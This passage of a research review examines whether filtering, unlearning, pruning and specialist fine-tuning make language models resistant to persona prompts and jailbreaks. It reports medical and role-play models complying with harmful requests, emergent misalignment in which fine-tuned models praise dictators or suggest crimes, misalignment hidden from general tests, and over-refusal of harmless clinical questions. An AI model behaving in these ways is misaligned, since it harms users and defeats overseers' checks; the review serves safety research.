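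To measure the loss of ability, the researchers estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the full amount when placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, and about 1/30 when the filter dropped whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

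Their comparison with unlearning shows a smaller advantage for ordinary filtering than *Deep Ignorance* reports. They retrained each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered one. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, but the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. The studies differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that filtering's advantage over unlearning depends heavily on how well the filter works.

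### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering needs accurate labels, because a model can learn the unwanted subject from text that was mislabelled as harmless. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* tolerates some labelling mistakes by reserving a small part of the network for that subject. Text labelled as belonging to the subject, such as biology, can change only the reserved weights. Those weights are turned off while the network trains on text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

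Unlabelled biology text should still affect mostly the reserved weights, because they already handle that subject. The researchers saw this pattern in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material. They then removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the subject took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed just as much retraining, but the filter had also discarded neighbouring subjects. The new method used about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

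Roland and colleagues add a small module for each of several subjects to a shared core. Virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. Ordinary text updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without a module. In a test on children's stories, a model with the right module on did as well on that module's topic as an ordinary model after 95% of its training. With the module for stories about deadlines off, the model did as well on those stories as an ordinary model after 61% of its training. The corresponding figures for separately filtered models were 96% and 65%. The drop is modest, probably because stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories.

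One training run produced five versions of the model at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. The team also separated virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in an 800-million-parameter model. If the deployer fixes which modules are active in advance, like a fixed ceiling in Rauba and colleagues' scheme, a persona prompt can't switch on the others.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

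A developer who already has a general model may not want to start again with cleaner data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then train a new model with random starting weights to imitate it. The new model doesn't inherit the suppressed knowledge that remains in the old one's weights.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of a model's starting weights. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English one. When retrained on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the model with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as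 the English model did. Two models can therefore behave alike on the text used to compare them and still differ in what they retain.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the model is completely random. At $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.8, plus a little noise. More damage costs more repair but leaves less of the old knowledge. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation and with labels on only 0.01% of the training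 data. These results come from small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The method also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions.

This probably matters less for persona prompts than for retraining, because a user who can only write prompts sees only the model's outputs, which imitation is meant to preserve. If a persona prompt draws a fact out of the unlearned model, the copy might give it too, or might have lost it because the imitation never covered that kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues tested recovery by retraining, so their results don't show which is more likely.

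### What a persona could draw out

None of these experiments used persona prompts, so protection against them is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for dangerous instructions, because personas work mainly by getting a model to give information it would otherwise withhold. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no refusal training for a persona to overcome, and the best of them still did no better than guessing on the stricter test. Removing refusals can't do much when the model wasn't refusing and lacked the answer.

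Two things limit this inference. First, a prompt can change how well a model uses partial knowledge, and filtering protected less well than circuit breakers when the prompt included worked examples. Second, someone who casts a filtered assistant as a virologist can also paste in a paper, and an assistant with web search might find the paper on its own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could have found the information without the model, so the added danger may be small. But the model could still explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't understand it alone.

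Missing knowledge can, however, make bad professional advice worse. On common health questions, the models trained without medical tokens were about ten times less correct than an unfiltered model. Some answers were gibberish, but others were fluent and false, such as one agreeing that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

Refusal training may reduce this danger. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders declined about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The researchers suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This partly answers the objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise it. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical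 ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily train them to discuss one and decline questions about another. It is unknown whether the models would still refuse if told to play a doctor.

### Whether a narrow model can be useful

All of these methods remove one subject from otherwise broad training. A model trained only for its job would be much narrower, but it may be hard to train. Michaud and colleagues found that training on easier puzzles helped networks learn a hard one. This was partly because the easier puzzles were steps towards the hard one, but it also helped networks with a single hidden layer, which have no later hidden layer to combine the steps. Breadth therefore seems to help learning in some other way too, and nobody choosing training text for a banking model could be sure which apparently irrelevant material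 it needs.

A developer can instead start with a general model and cut it down. In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues wanted a small network that recognised only even handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. They compared training one from scratch with distilling or pruning a larger network. Pruning needed fewer examples for a network of a given size. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

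They then tried to make a language model specialised in Python code. They deleted parts of Llama-3.2-1B and trained what was left on Python files, which quickly repaired most of the damage from the deletions. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning this way worked substantially better than training a new model or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't tune every method fully, though, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

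Pruning may not remove dangerous knowledge. After the repair, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If Python had its own neurons, careful selection should have worked better, so the pruned model may have kept bits of everything else. Michaud and colleagues didn't test their digit and Python models outside the narrow task, so they don't know whether the Python model had forgotten any chemistry.

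Together with the work of Lee and colleagues, this suggests a conflict between efficiency and safety. Pruning is efficient because it reuses weights that already contain useful skills, but they may contain unwanted skills too. A fresh copy retains fewer unwanted skills but takes more compute to train. The penalty that Michaud and colleagues used to separate skills might reduce this conflict, but they showed robust removal only in toy networks.

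They also question whether a narrow model can be as good as a general one. In principle, this should be possible if a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, because a developer could extract the ones a job needs, but it may not be possible if the intelligence comes from a single general method of thinking.

For most deployers, a broad model with a few subjects missing looks more practical than a narrow one. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% of the documents and barely changed the general scores. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable story topics from 4 to 20, the separation weakened only modestly. A bank could use such a model without working out how much its assistant relies on unrelated subjects such as Roman history. However, the training data would still cover far more than banking and include many unpleasant characters.

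### Toxic text and the control of toxicity

The evidence for filtering out those characters is poor. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers also try to reduce toxicity after this training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and then applied several detoxification methods. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts about minority groups from 0 to 100.

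| Method applied afterwards | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model without any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The weak-steering result is the most convincing, because the two models remained about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions considerably more than the other model's, so its score of 2.6 makes it look better than it is. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text was toxic.

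Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores ideas. It has more ideas to represent than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of an idea $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for, say, informal speech, pushing against one also pushes hard against the other. In a toy network, entanglement fell sharply as a rare pattern became more common in the training data. In Olmo, simple classifiers could pick out toxicity from the internal activity more accurately after training on 4chan. A model that has seen more abuse seems to represent it more distinctly, which gives later training a clearer target.

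The clean model was trained on almost no toxic text and still scored 41.4, only 8 points below the other model. The missing 10% was evidently not the only source of bad language, which is what critics of narrowing would predict.

O'Brien and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing two chat models of 1.7 billion parameters from other researchers, one of them trained on text from which toxic and harmful content had been removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by retraining, and it was substantially easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, which need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford add a plausible reason. A model trained without medical text is unfamiliar with medical terms, while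 a model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the words that toxic text uses, but in innocent sentences.

Training on cleaner data, then, probably does little to stop a persona prompt from making a support assistant abusive, and it could make later training against abuse less effective. The second effect is uncertain. In an adversarial test by Li and colleagues, strongly steered models gave harmful answers to 46% of 200 prompts after clean training and 38.5% after toxic training, but with so few prompts, chance could produce this gap. They mention role-play only as a setting where leaving out bad data might have unintended effects. Their paired models would suit a persona test well because they were trained on the same clean text and differ only in how much toxic text was added.

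## What narrow fine-tuning does to safety and character

A company that wants a medical or legal model can fine-tune a general one on examples from the field instead of removing knowledge from it. The resulting model has a narrower purpose, and buyers may assume that it is also safer. Medicine is a good field in which to test this assumption. Several developers have released medical versions of general models, so researchers can compare the same model before and after its specialist training.

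### Medical models and the general models behind them

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese. The researchers used other models to write questions that violate 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, and to spread each question over a conversation that starts innocently and becomes harmful. The test set had 2,345 conversations of three user messages each. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged their scores.

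Two of the medical models are fine-tuned versions of general Qwen3 models. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The larger model remained safer than the smaller one, but its score fell further. The weakness also appeared in English. The larger medical model gave no seriously harmful answer across all three messages in 17% of the Japanese conversations and 8% of the English ones.

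Some of the conversations used fictional framing or invented authority figures, which resemble persona prompts. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for these conversations in the matched pairs, so their figures show a loss of safety under pressure in general.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) found a far larger loss in one pair. Its benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 dangerous medical requests, split evenly among ten categories such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. A judge model decided whether each answer contained anything unsafe and whether it gave concrete steps someone could follow. The table shows a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three fine-tuned versions of it by other developers.

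| Model | Further training | Unsafe answers | Answers with concrete harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| FuseChat | General conversation | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

UltraMedical gave unsafe answers 38 times as often as the model it came from. The other medical version was only slightly less safe than the original model, and about as safe as the version trained on general conversation. Medical content therefore can't fully explain the increase, and something specific to UltraMedical's training must have caused most of it.

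The paper also argues that medical training makes harmful answers more specific, but the overall figures don't support this. About 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained concrete steps, compared with about 94% of the original model's, although the original gave so few unsafe answers that its percentage is uncertain. UltraMedical's main problem was that it complied much more often than the original.

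Some of MedHarm's requests are direct, some use role play or fiction, and about 40% use a professional pretext such as a toxicology report. Li and colleagues don't publish separate rates for role play, so readers can't calculate a persona effect from this study either.

### A conflicting result from hospital robots

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) found no general loss of safety. The study had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medicine. Each model could refuse or write commands for the robot, and a judge model decided whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

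Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models in the study, and seven of these had lower violation rates than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rates were 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. UltraMedical, the worst performer in the MedHarm table, was consistently safer than the general Llama models in this study. The Aloe models, another medical family, were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

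The models' starting points may explain part of the conflict. Llama models already violated the principles in 81% of cases on average in the robot test, so they had little room to get worse, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost completely safe on MedHarm before fine-tuning. The tasks also differ, and a model may do less harm in the robot test simply because medical training made it worse at writing robot commands. The system prompt gave every model the role of a robot attendant, but no prompt asked for a harmful character.

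In the robot study, Nakao and Takemoto also tried instructions in place of training. They added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, but the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, the small, specialised MedGemma model refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

In all three benchmarks, results depended heavily on the underlying model. The median violation rate in the robot test was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for those with open weights. GPT-5.3, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of MedHarm's requests. A deployer choosing between a leading general model and a small medical one would probably get fewer harmful answers from the general one. But the two also differ in size, age and safety training, so comparing them can't show that specialising caused the harm. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang,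 Jin and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, has the same limitation, because it ranked two medical models last of 11 but did not compare them with the models they came from.

### Why a specialised model may refuse less

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely. For $N$ questions $x_i$ with example answers $y_i$, it lowers the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

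If every training example is a full answer to a medical question, training makes such answers more likely, and no example rewards the model for refusing. Li and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, saying that training reinforces the field's usual kind of answer without equally strengthening refusal.

The dangerous requests also resemble the training questions. A question about a lethal dose shares most of its vocabulary with one about a safe dose, and a model trained to answer thousands of safe-dose questions may treat them alike. Similarly, a banking model trained on helpful answers about transfers might readily explain how to move money without attracting attention. If refusal is only a shallow change to how a model uses what it knows, as some of the earlier evidence suggests, fairly little training could remove it.

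If this explanation is right, the loss should be greatest inside the model's own field. The medical benchmarks can't confirm that, because they contain only medical requests. They don't test whether a medical model also becomes more likely to help with, say, a burglary.

Adding refusals to the training data should help, and the Aloe models, whose developers included safety examples alongside the medical ones, offer some evidence that it does. The Llama version of Aloe gave unsafe answers to 23.9% of MedHarm's requests, compared with 59.7% for the base model it came from. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta post-trained from the same base, gave unsafe answers to only 1.6%.

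A filter can also make up for much of the lost safety. When Li and colleagues put the classifier Llama-Guard in front of OpenBioLLM, another medical model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. But the classifier also blocked about 7% of ordinary clinical questions. Its refusals offered no medical guidance, so even a model that had previously scored well for safe and useful advice fell almost to zero on that measure.

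### Models trained to play a character

Some developers fine-tune a model to play a single character, for a game or a companion app. Of all the kinds of fine-tuning, this is the most like a permanent persona prompt.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one for each character in a public collection of role-play dialogue. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 74.8% on average. The copy that played Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify a harmful answer.

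Refusal rates varied widely by character. The copy trained as Queen Catherine refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 89%. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 45%, and the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused 24%. The training data taught the copies how these characters talk, and the copies that learned a villain's style also became more willing to help with crimes.

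These results are direct evidence only about roles trained into a model, not roles a user requests. Comparing the two would require the original model's refusal rate when a prompt merely described each character. For that condition, Zhao and colleagues' comparison of prompts includes only a role-play score. That score rose from 19.6 to 21.5 with the prompt and to 27.3 with training. A trained character is therefore more convincing than a prompted one, but these results don't show how much more dangerous it is.

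Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, classed 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue. As the villains' share rose, scores for avoiding offensiveness and bias fell steadily, while the model's knowledge of its characters and imitation of their style improved. The safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they measure which answers the model picks as acceptable more than what it would write. Still, the steady decline is hard to attribute to role-play training in general, since every mixture consisted of role play.

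### Keeping refusals while the character develops

Zhao and colleagues also tried to preserve safety during this training. They reasoned that some of a character's lines do more damage than others, and that the damaging ones differ between characters. To find them, they used the original model with two system prompts. One described the character, and the other added unsafe instructions to the same description. Let $p_{\text{role}}$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the probabilities that the model gives to a line from the training data under these prompts. The method flags the line if

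$$p_{\text{unsafe}}>p_{\text{role}}$$

Suppose a boastful line by Gaston has a probability of 0.004 with his description alone and 0.010 with the unsafe instructions added. The method flags the line because the unsafe instructions make it more likely. The method flagged 41% of Gaston's lines and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

The model still trains on every line, but with a penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{role}}+\lambda D$$

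Here $L_{\text{role}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $D$ measures how far the model's outputs on the flagged lines have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives average refusal rates over ten characters and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
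| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The penalty recovered more than half of the lost refusals in every model, and role-play scores were about as high as with ordinary training. Four earlier methods, which select safer training data or limit how training changes the model, raised LLaMA's refusal rate only to between 74% and 78%. On Gemma, they all did worse than ordinary training. Another method, which works while the model is writing and doesn't change the training, restored nearly all of LLaMA's refusals but kept less than half of the improvement in role play.

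Resistance to jailbreaks was harder to preserve. LLaMA resisted 79% of jailbreaks before role-play training, 46% after it and 62% with the penalty. Qwen and Gemma resisted slightly more after ordinary training than before. Zhao and colleagues suspect that role-play training had made the models worse at understanding disguised requests. If so, the increase would reflect a loss of ability rather than better safety.

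None of these experiments gave a model trained to play one character a prompt to play a different one. They therefore don't show whether a child could still turn a toy trained to be a gentle bear into Freddy Krueger, or whether that would be harder than with a general model told to be a bear. The benign characters' high refusal rates are mildly encouraging, but they were still below the original model's.

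### Training on insecure code

In the medical and role-play results, the training was at least loosely related to the harm. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training can also cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than code. Such answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

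*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that control training on secure code had no such effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Since the code was nearly identical in both cases, it can't alone have taught the models to praise dictators. The difference was what the code implied about the person who wrote it. A helpful teacher might supply flawed code for a lesson, but someone who slips it to an unsuspecting customer is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

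This fits the view of a model as a collection of characters. Training on sabotaged code would strengthen the characters who sabotage, and those characters would also hold objectionable views on unrelated subjects, such as dictators. The model then becomes more likely to act as a saboteur by default, without a persona prompt.

The contrast with educational code doesn't appear in every model. Harmful answers were rare when Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on either dataset, at 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in more sensitive measurements of how training began to change the model.

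### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to other fields and looked for the cause inside the model. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, education and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time.

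OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training a model on wrong answers in any of the fields tested made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

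In law, finance and education, these experiments used only artificial training data and didn't test products that lawyers, banks or schools use. The result with correct answers suggests that a bank training a model on accurate answers about fees shouldn't expect it to recommend crimes. But the bank's data has to be mostly right. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, and once three quarters of the code answers were.

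To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space and often corresponds to a recognisable idea. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave about 2.1 million features.
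2. They ran the model on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether it removed misalignment.
4. They examined the text that most strongly activated the ten most effective features.

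The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". It links emergent misalignment to persona prompts because it is also strongly active during jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. A persona prompt and training on bad advice therefore seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms, although the prompt activates the character only for one conversation, while training makes it more active in all of them.

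Training on bad advice also weakens the Assistant, the model's default character. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the feature whose activity fell most after this training is normally most active just as the Assistant begins to reply, and responds to clear, practical explanations. Restoring this feature's activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. *The Assistant Axis* similarly found that models give more harmful answers as they move away from their default character, though in that study prompts caused the movement.

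A model's character can begin to shift before ordinary tests detect it. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active while the misalignment score was still zero. A persona prompt might more easily elicit misaligned behavior from such a model, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Challenges and refinements in 2026

Later work has supported parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from these documents reliably made models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves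 did not. Training a model on responses it must give apparently affects its character more than training it on stories about other people. This may also be why villains' dialogue did damage in the role-play experiments.

Nadaf tested whether the persona causes misalignment to spread. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from these differences and blocked them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice produced misalignment in up to 45.4%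 of answers.

This is strong causal evidence, though from one model. Blocking the directions is less useful as a remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour. After training, three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights failed.

The strongest challenge comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), in which Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the harm spreads in a fairly ordinary way, from the training data to similar questions. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training questions in the original model's internal space. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero.

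Changing only the form of the training data, from advice to code or from code to advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated in models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). By contrast, the effect of persona prompts did not decline with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

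That conclusion may go too far. A prompt that names a villain applies to the whole conversation, while training on bad medical advice might activate a similar villain mostly on questions that resemble medical ones. The two could therefore share a mechanism but affect different ranges of questions. Still, the results are evidence against the simple view that narrow training replaces the Assistant with one evil character in every context. They also suggest that deployers should first check for harmful answers to questions close in subject and form to the training data.

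The new character isn't always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved badly described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. Asking a specialised model about its own character is therefore a poor safety test. A single misalignment rate can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in markedly different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour.

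### Whether the damage can be undone

Retraining can reduce emergent misalignment to near zero. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%. But after more of this training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may stop the harm from spreading without removing its source.

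More recent work strengthens that doubt. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies, including later training on harmless data and mixing harmless data in from the start, can hide misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the original training. A persona prompt could resemble that training by accident. If a company trained a model on careless financial advice and then corrected it with general conversation, a user who asked it to play a careless financial adviser might recreate the conditions in which it learned to misbehave. This is an inference, since the hidden triggers in that research were keywords and contexts, not necessarily roles.

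### Adding a speciality without removing anything

Most of the training described here was narrow, but none of it was designed to remove the model's other abilities. UltraMedical's worst results included those on medicalised requests about chemical and biological weapons. A medical assistant has no use for that information, but medical training had evidently not removed it. The training had instead changed how readily the model answered.

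Unlike data filtering, ordinary specialist training preserves a model's competence, or raises it within the field, and can make the model more compliant with harmful requests even without a persona prompt. Persona prompts may then have a smaller effect only because the model already complies more often. UltraMedical gives unsafe answers to 61% of MedHarm's requests, some of which use role play, so further persona prompts could raise that rate by at most 39 percentage points.

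Fine-tuning a general model on a bank's customer conversations will teach it more about overdrafts but won't remove its knowledge of chemistry, so a prompt that casts it as a rogue chemist can still draw on that knowledge. If the conversations contain no refusals, the model may also become a little easier to persuade to adopt the persona.
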